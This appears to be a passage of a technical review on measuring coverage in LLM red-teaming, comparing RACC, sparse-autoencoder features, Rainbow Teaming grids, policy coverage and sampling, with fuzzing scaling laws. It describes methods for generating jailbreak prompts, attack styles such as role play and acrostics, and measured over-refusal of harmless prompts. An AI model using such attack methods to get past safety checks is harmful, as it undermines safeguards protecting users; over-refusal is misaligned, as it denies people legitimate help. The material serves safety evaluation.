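Wei and colleagues set three requirements for a coverage measure. Harmless prompts should add nothing, paraphrases of prompts already in the test set should add nothing, and prompts that make the model misbehave should add a lot. To check these requirements, they started with a set of plain harmful requests and added an equal number of prompts, one type at a time: new harmful requests, paraphrases written by Vicuna, ordinary instructions, or successful jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage rise in coverage, averaged over three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The RACC columns average RACC's six criteria, and the neuron columns average five older criteria.

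| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh harmful requests | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

RACC does best on harmless prompts, which add little to its score but raise neuron coverage more than anything else in the table. When harmless prompts replaced some of the harmful ones on ORBench, with the test set kept the same size, RACC's score fell by 9.57% and the neuron score rose by 30.35%.

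RACC handles paraphrases less well. They add 30% as much coverage as fresh requests on SorryBench and 61% as much on ORBench, so a generator rewarded for RACC coverage could still get a good part of the reward by rewording old prompts.

The results for jailbreaks conflict. In the main experiment, jailbreaks added more coverage than fresh requests on both benchmarks, though the difference for Vicuna on SorryBench was only 0.01 points. Wei and colleagues varied the thresholds in later runs on Vicuna to see whether the findings held. At the default settings, those runs give twelve comparisons (six criteria on each of two benchmarks), and jailbreaks added more coverage in only two. On SorryBench, for example, fresh requests raised pairwise coverage by 9.80% and jailbreaks by 1.60%. The paper describes the jailbreak gains as consistently and substantially larger, which doesn't match its own tables.

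It isn't clear that a coverage measure should favour known failures. Edge counts are useful to a fuzzer because they let it keep harmless inputs like "bood". If a coverage score rises mostly when an attack has worked, it duplicates the judge's result and helps less in choosing seeds from the prompts that drew safe replies.

Still, a score that can predict an attack's success before the target model replies would save time, and Wei and colleagues tested whether coverage can do this. They mixed successful and failed attacks, with 70% failures, grouped them into batches, and ranked the batches by how much coverage each would add. The first half of the batches contained an average of 110 successful attacks when ranked by RACC's combined score and 89 when ranked by neuron coverage. The attacks selected by RACC also covered 37 of the 44 harm categories, compared with 33 for neuron coverage. This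 is better evidence than the differences between jailbreaks and everyday questions, because both groups here consist of attacks. RACC's advantage is modest, however. The area under the curve of successes found against batches taken is 0.66 for RACC and 0.56 for neuron coverage, where a random order would give 0.5.

RACC is much better than neuron coverage at filtering out useless prompts. In a SorryBench pool where half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless instructions, 70% of the prompts RACC ranked in the top half were useful, compared with 25% for neuron coverage and the 50% expected from random selection. A developer could use RACC to filter a generator's output before running the target model on it.

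Even so, a prompt with a high score isn't necessarily harmful. Wei and colleagues looked for the single ORBench prompt that added most to each criterion. For pairwise coverage, it was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, which scored above the threshold on 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs. ORBench labels this prompt toxic, but it is a reasonable question to ask a chatbot. RACC finds how its calibration prompts differ from one another, but it doesn't check whether those differences are harmful.

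### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few ingredients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give the standard form. For an activation **x** with *d* numbers, the autoencoder computes:

**z** = ReLU(**x***W*)  and  **x̂** = **z***W*ᵀ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **z** has *k* entries, one per feature, where *k* is much larger than *d*. Training adjusts the weights *W* to make this quantity small:

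‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*‖**z**‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the right-hand term penalises using many features or using them strongly. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, but it keeps only the 20 strongest for each token. Because it can use so few at a time, it works best when each feature stands for something that occurs on its own in text.

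The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they have to be named afterwards. Li and colleagues collected the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise them and rate their relevance to the task. Feature 2039 responds to questions about whom or what to rob, feature 17612 to cheating in exams, and feature 46477 to the word "According". Two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had marked as relevant to toxicity. They confirmed 84%, rejected 5%, and were unsure or disagreed with each other about the rest.

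Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released autoencoders for seven of the Qwen models and offer two reasons to take such features seriously as units of coverage. A handful of features can act as a detector of toxic English text, with an F1 score above 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Feature coverage also helps to show when a test set repeats itself. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of features that the samples in *S* activate. For a benchmark *D*, the expected coverage of a random subset of *n* samples is:

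*c_n* = average of |*F*(*S*)| / |*F*(*D*)| over subsets *S* of size *n*

If *c_n* rises quickly and then flattens, most of the samples activate features that others have already activated. Deng and colleagues combined this curve with the number of features per sample to rank 17 benchmarks by redundancy. They also ranked the benchmarks by a direct test of how few samples could reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. The two redundancy rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code, general knowledge and similar skills, so it is only a reasonable guess that the result extends to safety prompts.

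### Writing data for missing features

Li and colleagues define coverage relative to a large reference collection, the anchor set. Let *F* be the features relevant to the task. Then:

coverage = (features in *F* that the generated data activate) / (features in *F* that the anchor set activates)

The missing features are those that the anchor set activates and the current data don't. For toxicity detection, the anchor set was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations that includes attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Li and colleagues found 214 missing features.

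The system fills each gap in two steps. First, a generator writes a few prompts from the feature's description, and the autoencoder measures how strongly each one activates the feature. Then the system gives the generator one strong example and one weak one, asks for more like the strong one, and keeps only the results that activate the feature. The resulting 200 examples covered 81.8% of the targets, compared with 69.6% for prompting from the description alone. Both figures count any activation above zero. With a threshold of 1.0, coverage drops to 45.8% and 40.8%, respectively.

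The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise toxic prompts and tested it on 2,853 real user queries, 7.33% of them toxic. They scored how well it ranked toxic queries above harmless ones, with 100 for a perfect ranking and about 7 for a random one. The score rose from 38.97 without the synthetic data to 62.60 with it. The best competing method reached 58.83 with the same amount of synthetic data.

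A control with randomly chosen features scored 50.61, so about half of the improvement came from writing varied prompts around any features and the other half from targeting the missing ones. Li and colleagues also tested coverage more directly by writing data for 30%, 60% and all of the missing features and training only the classifier's final layer. The score rose with coverage, from 45.60 to 46.62 to 49.12. It also rose with coverage when they held the number of examples at 200, so having more data doesn't explain the increase.

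All this concerns a classifier that sorts prompts. Such a classifier could be part of a judge or a filter, but its score doesn't measure whether a chat model would give fewer unsafe replies. *Qwen-Scope* tests the replies directly.

Deng and colleagues worked with Qwen3-8B and an autoencoder of about 65,000 features on its thirtieth layer. A judge model read the description of each feature and rated how useful it would be for safety training. The features above a cut-off became the target set *T*, and the coverage of a dataset *D* is:

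Cov(*D*) = (number of features in *T* that at least one example in *D* activates) / |*T*|

The system prioritizes targets that a sample of existing safety data never activates. For each target, GPT-4 writes a direct request and then rewrites it in several jailbreak styles. A second model, usually GPT-3.5, writes the desired reply, refusing harmful requests and answering the others helpfully. As in *Less is Enough*, the system discards any example that doesn't activate its target.

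With this method, the synthetic data covered 99.74% of the target set. The same number of safety examples written without targets left a substantial part of the set uncovered. So did samples from WildJailbreak, an existing safety dataset, where coverage grew more and more slowly as the sample size increased. But the comparison favors the targeted method, because it selects examples that activate the targets, which almost guarantees high coverage, while the other two methods did not select for coverage.

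The effect on the trained model matters more. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various kinds of safety data, then tested it on harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy here is the average of the share of harmful prompts that did not get an unsafe reply and the share of harmless prompts that the model answered.

| Safety data | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
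|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted data raised accuracy by almost six points over the untargeted data, and with 8,000 safety examples it came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000 real ones. The whole improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time compared with 20% for untargeted synthetic data and 22% for real data alone.

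That increase may be due to chance. Every rate in the results is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind, so the difference between 20% and 24% would be eight replies. The drop in refusals from 36% to 20.5% would be 31 replies, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Reducing over-refusal with so few resources is useful, but near-total coverage of the safety features did not make the model harder to attack.

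A likely reason for the pattern is that the method produces harmful and harmless requests on the same unusual subjects, so the model learns to tell them apart instead of refusing the whole subject. We can't tell how much the 99.74% coverage itself contributed, because Deng and colleagues didn't train a model on targeted data that covered fewer features, such as half of them.

Both systems look for features that the training data never activate, but unlike a fuzzer, they also don't test whether the target model misbehaves when a prompt activates those features. Some of the gaps they fill may be subjects that the model already handles well. A coverage-guided loop would first send the new prompts to the model and have a judge read the replies.

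### What a fixed list leaves out

A compiler lists every edge in a program automatically, but a list of safety concepts depends on someone's choice of examples or on a model's assessment of what matters. A search guided by such a list is unlikely to target concepts missing from it.

RACC's coverage scores fell when test prompts came from harm categories missing from its calibration set. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from only two of ORBench's ten categories and then measured test sets of 100 prompts. Prompts from two other categories scored 25.10% lower than prompts from the same two, averaged over the six criteria. Even cluster boundary coverage, which is meant to reward prompts far from the known clusters, fell by 43%. Wei and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that RACC responds to the concepts it was calibrated on, but it's a serious weakness for a team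 searching for unknown failures. A generator guided by coverage would score lower when it moved into an unfamiliar kind of harm, which would push it back toward familiar ones.

A calibration set works better when it has more categories and more prompts. When the set included every category in the benchmark, test sets with ten categories scored 52% higher than equally large sets with two, while the neuron criteria barely changed. With only 10 calibration prompts, RACC scored jailbreaks lower than fresh requests, which isn't surprising, since 10 points can define at most nine directions. But no calibration set can include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

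Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem because they learn from general text, without a list of harms, so their features could include concepts that no safety benchmark mentions. Much of that advantage is lost when a judge model selects only the features whose descriptions sound relevant to safety, because many jailbreaks work through their form. Acrostics were the most successful attacks in the study of Chinese prompts, but a feature for acrostics would seem to be about poetry, and the judge model would probably exclude it. It would probably also exclude features for role play, translation and unusual formatting. RACC, by contrast, counts whatever distinguishes its calibration prompts, so it could detect differences in form if those prompts varied in form.

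Li and colleagues narrow their list further by counting a feature as missing only if the anchor set activates it. The coverage score can therefore be perfect even when a subject appears in neither the anchor set nor the current data. Deng and colleagues avoid this restriction by including relevant features in their target set whether or not any dataset activates them. Language can also limit a list. In their toxicity experiments, features found with English text worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

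Neither system counts combinations of features. Both mark a feature as covered after one example, whatever else the example contains. With 65,536 features there are over two billion pairs, so the approach RACC takes with its 64 directions wouldn't work here.

The exact list of missing features may matter less than these objections imply, at least for the quality of training data. When Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the relevance of 20% of the features, the resulting set of missing features overlapped with the original by only 67%, but the classifier's score fell only from 62.60 to 59.69. They also found that Qwen2-7B improved more when trained on data aimed at Llama's missing features than on data aimed at its own. If the benefit came from filling gaps in a particular model, data aimed at that model's own missing features should have worked best. The features seem to act partly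 as a good source of varied topics, which is useful for generating data but makes the coverage percentage a less meaningful measure of what the model hasn't been tested on.

### Rounds of training and moving features

Each round of safety fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden states, which may change the units of coverage. A direction that used to track weapons may come to track something else, or the same prompt may no longer reach the threshold.

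A developer could measure every round with a frozen copy of the original model. The list of features would stay the same and the percentages would be comparable, but they would describe the original model rather than the one under test. The developer could instead derive the directions or train the autoencoder again after each round. This is practical because RACC needs only 100 calibration prompts, and Li and colleagues trained their autoencoder in about four and a half hours on four high-end graphics processors. However, the new features would not match the old ones one to one, so a rise from 70% to 80% might reflect a different list rather than better testing.

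There is some indirect evidence that features survive training. Another part of *Qwen-Scope* identifies features linked to endless repetition and uses them during reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards. At every step, the researchers amplified these features to make the model repeat itself, then penalised the result. Repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training. The models had already been fine-tuned, so the features evidently remained usable for this purpose. But repetition is a simple behaviour, and features for harmful subjects may be less usable after training that deliberately changes how the model responds to those subjects. Deng and colleagues list comparing features before and after training as future work.

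Only *Less is Enough* repeated the loop. RACC ranks and filters prompts but trains no model, and the safety part of *Qwen-Scope* fills its list once and then trains. In *Less is Enough*, Li and colleagues started with a classifier that had been trained on one set of synthetic data and scored 61.08. They searched it again for missing features, found 113, and wrote new examples that activated 64% of them. After further training on these examples, the score rose to 64.18.

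The second round therefore added about 3 points, compared with about 22 in the first. We would expect gains to shrink as the easy gaps fill up, but two rounds are too few to show where they level off. The researchers also report no control in which the classifier trained for a second round on untargeted data, so we can't tell how much of the 3 points came from finding new gaps and how much from extra training. They leave testing more rounds, including whether returns diminish, to later work.

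## Can coverage be counted from prompts and replies alone?

Coverage can be counted from text without access to the model's activations. A developer can list kinds of harm and ways of asking, then check which combinations the tests have tried. Retraining the target model doesn't change this list, whereas fine-tuning can shift the features counted in activations, so text-based figures from different rounds are easier to compare.

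### A grid of stored prompts

The best-known method of this kind comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing. An ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution, while a quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attack prompts. Their grid had ten risk categories, such as self-harm and criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling. One pass of the search has six steps:

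1. The program picks a stored prompt at random as the parent.
2. It picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts get low harm scores from a safety classifier.
3. The generator, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent to fit the target cell's risk category and then its attack style.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's, which happens about 24% of the time.
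5. The target model replies to the new prompt.
6. If the cell is empty, the new prompt goes in. Otherwise a judge compares the replies to the old and new prompts several times, in both orders, and the prompt with the more unsafe reply gets the cell.

| | Fuzzer | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Store | A corpus that can keep growing | One prompt per cell, so at most 100 |
| Mutation | Changes the input, then checks what it reached | Chooses a cell, then asks for a prompt to fit it |
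| Evidence of coverage | A log of the edges that ran | The instruction given to the generator |
| Reason to keep a new input | It reached a new edge or count | The cell was empty, or the reply was worse than the old one |
| Old entries | Stay in the corpus | Make way for a winning newcomer |

The search stores any prompt that falls in an empty cell, even one that the target model refused. A refused prompt can still lead to a successful one, as "bood" did in the toy program. Samvelyan and colleagues measured how much reusing stored prompts helps on another task, writing trivia questions that a model gets wrong. A search that reused stored questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for one that wrote every question from scratch. Reusing stored prompts also worked better in the safety task.

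The evidence of coverage is weaker than in a fuzzer. Samvelyan and colleagues chose not to use a classifier to check each prompt's cell, partly because classifiers make mistakes. A prompt can therefore occupy a role-play cell without containing much role play. The grid also stops giving coverage feedback once every cell is full, leaving only the judge's comparisons to guide the search.

### What a full grid leaves open

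After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B or Llama 3-Instruct 8B, about 92 of the 100 stored prompts drew a reply that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The figure was 98 for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

A high figure doesn't guarantee variety, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt can fill several cells with small changes. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the wording filter in step 4, the success rate rose to 99%, so a developer who looked only at the grid would have preferred the new set. But its prompts were much more alike, with self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

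The same project tested the prompts as training data. Fifteen searches against Llama 2-chat 7B produced 1,500 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the prompts from 12 of the searches, paired with safe refusals written by a larger model, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The share of replies labeled unsafe fell from 92% to 0.3% when GPT-4 did the labeling, and from 95% to 0.7% when Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, did. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge each fell by less than one percentage point.

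They then ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the prompts it stored were successful attacks. This is a better estimate of the remaining weakness than 0.3%, because the new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model, while the 300 test prompts came from searches against the old one. The 39% rate is still a large improvement on 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to help but didn't run them. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that developers also used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

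*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that score steps of reasoning, but its distinction between three kinds of covered cell is useful here: cells that a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells where someone has established an upper limit on the failures that remain after retraining. The original Rainbow Teaming search visited 100 cells and found failures in about 92. The new search found failures in about 39. The other 61 or so may be safe, or 2,000 iterations may have been too few to find the failures in them.

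Even a reliable count of repaired cells wouldn't limit how severe the worst remaining failure could be. Suppose a grid has two cells, one harmless and one dangerous. Repairing the harmless cell gives 50% coverage and leaves the worst failure untouched. Shihab and Afrin prove more generally that no percentage below 100% can guarantee a less severe worst case. The percentage does limit how many cells can be bad. If 96% are repaired, at most 4% can have failures more severe than the repaired level.

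They also simulated a grid of 576 cells with severities from 0 to 1. The worst severity among the unrepaired cells was 0.95 both when 55% of the cells had been repaired and when 82% had. It was still 0.62 at 96%, and the last unrepaired cell had a severity of 0.15.

### Adding a third axis

Suppose a team has filled a grid of 10 risk categories by 10 styles, all in English, and then adds a third axis of 10 languages, including English. The grid grows from 100 cells to 1,000. The existing prompts fill 100 of them, and the other 900 have no seed. Coverage drops from 100% to 10%, although neither the tests nor the model has changed.

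The search budget also has to stretch further. If the program makes 2,000 attempts and picks cells at random, each cell of the small grid gets 20 attempts on average and each cell of the large grid gets two. The chance that the program never picks a particular cell in the large grid is:

(1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

About 135 cells would therefore remain untried, whereas in the small grid the chance of missing a given cell is about two in a billion. Having the generator translate prompts from neighbouring cells and favour weak cells would help. But every new axis multiplies the number of cells, so a grid has to leave out most of the ways in which prompts differ.

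### Later grid methods

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. A judge scores each new prompt's reply separately, and the program stores every prompt that scores above 0.6. Against one model, it collected 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. This suits a developer who needs training data, but the fixed threshold excludes weaker prompts that might have led to stronger ones. Samvelyan and colleagues had preferred paired comparisons because prompts that reach the maximum numerical score can't be ranked against each other. They also worried that the search would exploit the judge's mistakes.

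*Ruby Teaming*, another successor, added a memory of successful attacks. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search over attack strategies and encodings instead of prompt text. Every cell then has a label that a defender can understand, but the search space is smaller.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, came closer to a fuzzer by measuring which cell of a grid each prompt falls in. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Llama Guard assigns the risk category from the prompt and the target's reply, and another model identifies the attack style. The researchers split the styles among four generators and rewarded each for unsafe replies that matched the requested cell. The table gives the share of cells that each method filled for three target models.

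| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Generator rewarded only for harm | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Generator also trained for varied embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Rainbow Teaming's low figures suggest that many prompts don't land in the cells the generator wrote them for. But the comparison favours the new method, because only that method trained its generators to fill this grid. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, their method still had the highest combined score for harm and coverage, so its advantage doesn't depend on one model's style labels.

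A filled cell also needn't contain a successful attack. The combined score is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell. For Gemma it was 93.9 over about 151 filled cells, an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A coverage figure of 98% doesn't reflect these scores.

### Coverage of written policies

A developer's safety policy is another ready-made list. The simplest measure is the share of its rules for which the tests have found at least one failure. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use a stricter version. For *P* rules and *L* languages, they define:

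coverage = (number of rule and language pairs with more than *N* distinct successful prompts) / (*P* × *L*)

Pairing each of Llama Guard's 14 rules with each of eight languages gives 112 pairs. Hu and colleagues set *N* at 1,000 for every 10,000 prompts generated, so a pair counts as covered only if more than 10% of the prompts succeed. In their main tests, a prompt succeeds only if all five sampled replies are unsafe. It must also differ enough in wording from the successful prompts already counted.

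This threshold makes the measure less useful for finding gaps. A rule with 999 distinct successful prompts would count as uncovered, even though the developer would have many failures to fix. The result also depends on both models, since high coverage can mean, as Hu and colleagues note, that the generator is effective or that the target is unsafe.

In English-only tests against Llama 3.1 8B, their generator covered 9 of the 14 rules, or 64.3%. After they fine-tuned it on its own successes, it covered 13, or 92.9%, and the average success rate rose from 21.1% to 56.2%. But its requests became less varied. The average number of topics per rule, estimated by clustering the prompts, fell from 196 to 182. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from the generator's training data, the number of topics rose to 346, but coverage fell to 12 rules. These topic counts depend on how wide the clusters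 are.

Fourteen units are also too few to show much detail. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both scored 64.3%. Llama Guard's rule on non-violent crime includes fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking, so a generator could cover the whole rule with hacking prompts alone.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model on successful attacks for two rounds. The original generator's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and its topic count fell from 196 to 165. The success rate of a generator they retrained against each new version of the target fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, but its topic count fell only from 321 to 306. They gave no coverage figures for these rounds, so we don't know whether the remaining failures were spread over as many rules as before.

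### Distance between texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖‖**b**‖)

A program can compute a prompt's novelty as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any stored prompt. For example, suppose the only stored prompt has the embedding (1, 0). A new prompt at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it and a novelty of 0.2, while one at (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. With a novelty threshold of 0.5, the program would add only the prompt at (0, 1) to the store.

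Measuring the distance between embeddings requires no list of categories, so it can reward a kind of attack that nobody has named. But it gives no percentage, because there is no complete set of texts to divide by, and a large distance may come from wording alone. A request rewritten in slang and again in legal language could yield two distant prompts that test the same weakness. Wang and colleagues make this objection and add that the threshold is hard to choose. In their results, though, the generator trained for varied embeddings filled 74% to 80% of a grid it wasn't trained to fill, compared with 58% to 68% for the one rewarded only for harm. Embedding distance is evidently of some use as a rough guide to new kinds of attack.

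Counting coverage from prompts and replies alone worked badly in a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools such as email. *T-MAP* (2026) uses an 8 × 8 grid but warns that grid coverage isn't a definitive measure of diversity, so it adds measures of wording, meaning and action. Four of the five search methods it compares had the same average cosine similarity between embeddings, 0.52, but their average number of distinct tool sequences that achieved a harmful goal ranged from 1.2 to 12.8. The embedding measure didn't detect this difference, though some of it reflects how often the attacks worked rather than how varied they were.

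Agents also leave a log of discrete steps, which chat replies lack. *T-MAP* records transitions from one tool to another, much as a fuzzer records edges. Ten tools allow 110 transitions, counting the end of the task as a destination. Its search uses this record to avoid transitions that often fail, whereas a coverage-guided search would look for transitions that no test has tried.

In principle, distance can provide the worst-case guarantee that a percentage can't. Let *r* be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. Suppose that no tested attack has a severity above *ε* after retraining, and that severity changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. Shihab and Afrin prove that:

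worst remaining severity ≤ *ε* + *K* × *r*

With *ε* = 0.02, *r* = 0.3 and *K* = 1, nothing worse than 0.32 remains. With *K* = 5, the limit is 1.52, which rules nothing out because the scale ends at 1. Natural language probably has a large *K*, since misspelling a single word can change a model's answer. A tester also can't list every possible attack to find *r*.

Some researchers look for a compromise between grids and distances. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that sorts prompts into "species" by the compatibility of their texts. The search has no predefined grid, so new groups can form as it proceeds. But groups based on text may separate prompts that exploit the same weakness.

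A grid is better for reporting what a team has tested, because anyone can read the label on an empty cell and write a prompt for it. But an attack outside the grid's categories has no cell. Embedding distance is more useful for noticing such attacks, as long as someone then checks whether they differ from earlier ones in more than wording.

### Coverage of replies

All these measures start from prompts, but a single prompt can produce many different replies. If an unsafe reply has probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *N* independent samples is:

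1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each sample has a probability *p* = 0.5% of failing, a single sample will almost certainly look safe. The chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 27% with 64 samples and 99.4% with 1,024.

Generating 1,024 full replies to every prompt is expensive, and most of them would be near-identical refusals. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, save effort by starting many replies and finishing only a few. To obtain 64 replies, their program:

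1. generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 replies;
2. keeps 256 of them and extends each by 64 tokens;
3. keeps 64 of those and extends each by up to 384 tokens.

This comes to at most 106,496 tokens, about a fifth of the 524,288 needed to complete all 1,024 replies at the same length.

The program chooses which replies to keep by maximising this quantity:

(average quality of the set) + *λ* × (average distance between its members)

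Quality is the typical probability that the model gave to each token, which helps to exclude gibberish, and *λ* sets the weight of variety. The selection uses no judge, so a judge's blind spots don't affect the search. But the distances come from the target model's hidden states, so this version doesn't measure text alone. Hajra and colleagues suggest computing the embeddings with a separate open model when the target's internals are unavailable, but they haven't tested this systematically.

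The method was tested on four open models with 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks. The table gives the average share of requests that drew at least one unsafe reply.

| Sampling method | 16 full replies | 64 full replies | 1,024 full replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 45% | 70% | 96.5% |
| Diverse beam search, an older method | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Start many, finish few | 83% | 96% | not applicable |

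With 64 replies, the new method found nearly as many vulnerable requests as ordinary sampling did with 1,024. In timed tests on two of the models, it took 8% to 29% as long. The unsafe replies it found for Qwen2.5-7B were also more varied than those from either alternative on all nine measures of wording and meaning.

Hajra and colleagues then used the unsafe replies as negative examples in safety training. Before this training, 75% of the test requests drew at least one unsafe reply in 64 ordinary samples. That share fell to 36% after training on replies from ordinary sampling, 41% with diverse beam search and 24% with the new method. They attribute the new method's better result to the wider range of failures it found. But the method usually found more unsafe replies as well as more varied ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

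Sampling many replies can't replace the search for new prompts. On Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 ordinary samples per request exposed failures on only 56% of the requests from one benchmark. Adding the same short phrase to every request raised this to 99% with just 64 ordinary samples. With the phrase, the model's most likely reply alone exposed failures on 64% of requests, so a team that tested one reply per prompt would have missed about a third of the failures.

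## Why does fuzzing yield less and less over time?

A fuzzer's chance of triggering a particular bug at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per test. The same formula gives the chance of finding an unsafe reply by repeated sampling. A large program can have many bugs, some of them millions of times less likely to be triggered than others. The fuzzer finds the common ones quickly, then keeps triggering them before it finds a rare one.

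### The price of one more bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this slowdown on almost 300 open-source programs, using AFL, Google's LibFuzzer and more than four years of processor time. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding additional bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each doubling adds only about as many new bugs as the one before. If one doubling adds one bug, finding ten more bugs takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many machines.

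Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The evidence is a plot of additional discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines. If the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional discoveries, the points lie on a straight line. The line explained 97.26% of the variation for known vulnerabilities in 25 benchmark programs. Across 263 other programs, it explained 98.83% for the number of fuzzing runs that ended in a crash and 99.60% for edges covered.

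For these plots, Böhme and Falk simulated additional machines by dividing the time stamps of existing runs, so that six hours on one machine became 45 minutes on eight. The finding about known bugs therefore follows from the arithmetic alone. The finding about new bugs rests on measurements of how discovery slows over time, though the plots for the 263 programs cover only three doublings.

Dividing the time stamps also assumes that every machine receives each new seed instantly. In a small experiment that actually ran fuzzers in parallel, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share seeds scaled little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers. Real fuzzing campaigns are therefore likely to need more machines than the law predicts.

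AFL's results on six larger programs were less regular. The corpus grew in line with the law on three and even more slowly on the other three. For Wireshark, a network analysis tool, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more than the equivalent of eight. For libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly jumped. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two separate, nearly straight stretches in the coverage curve, so a plateau can evidently end without anyone changing the fuzzer.

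### Deriving the curve

Suppose a program has several failure types and a random input triggers type *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The expected number of types found after *n* inputs is the sum of the chances of finding each one:

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Now suppose that each type is half as likely as the one before, so that *p*₁ = 1/2, *p*₂ = 1/4, *p*₃ = 1/8 and so on. The chances of having found some of these types are:

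| Failure type | Chance per input | Found within 1,000 inputs | Found within 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1 in 32 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8th | 1 in 256 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10th | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 12th | 1 in 4,096 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 15th | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 20th | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 25th | 1 in 33,554,432 | 0.003% | 3% |

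After 1,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first eight types and almost certainly missed the twentieth. Only a few types in between are in doubt. With more inputs, the few types in doubt are further down the list.

To see how fast it moves, consider what happens when the number of inputs doubles. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)² is nearly 1 − 2*p*, so running twice as many inputs has almost the same effect as doubling every probability. The eleventh type becomes as easy to find as the tenth was, the tenth as easy as the ninth was, and so on down the list. The fuzzer gains one type:

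*S*(2*n*) ≈ *S*(*n*) + 1, and therefore *S*(*n*) ≈ log₂(*n*)

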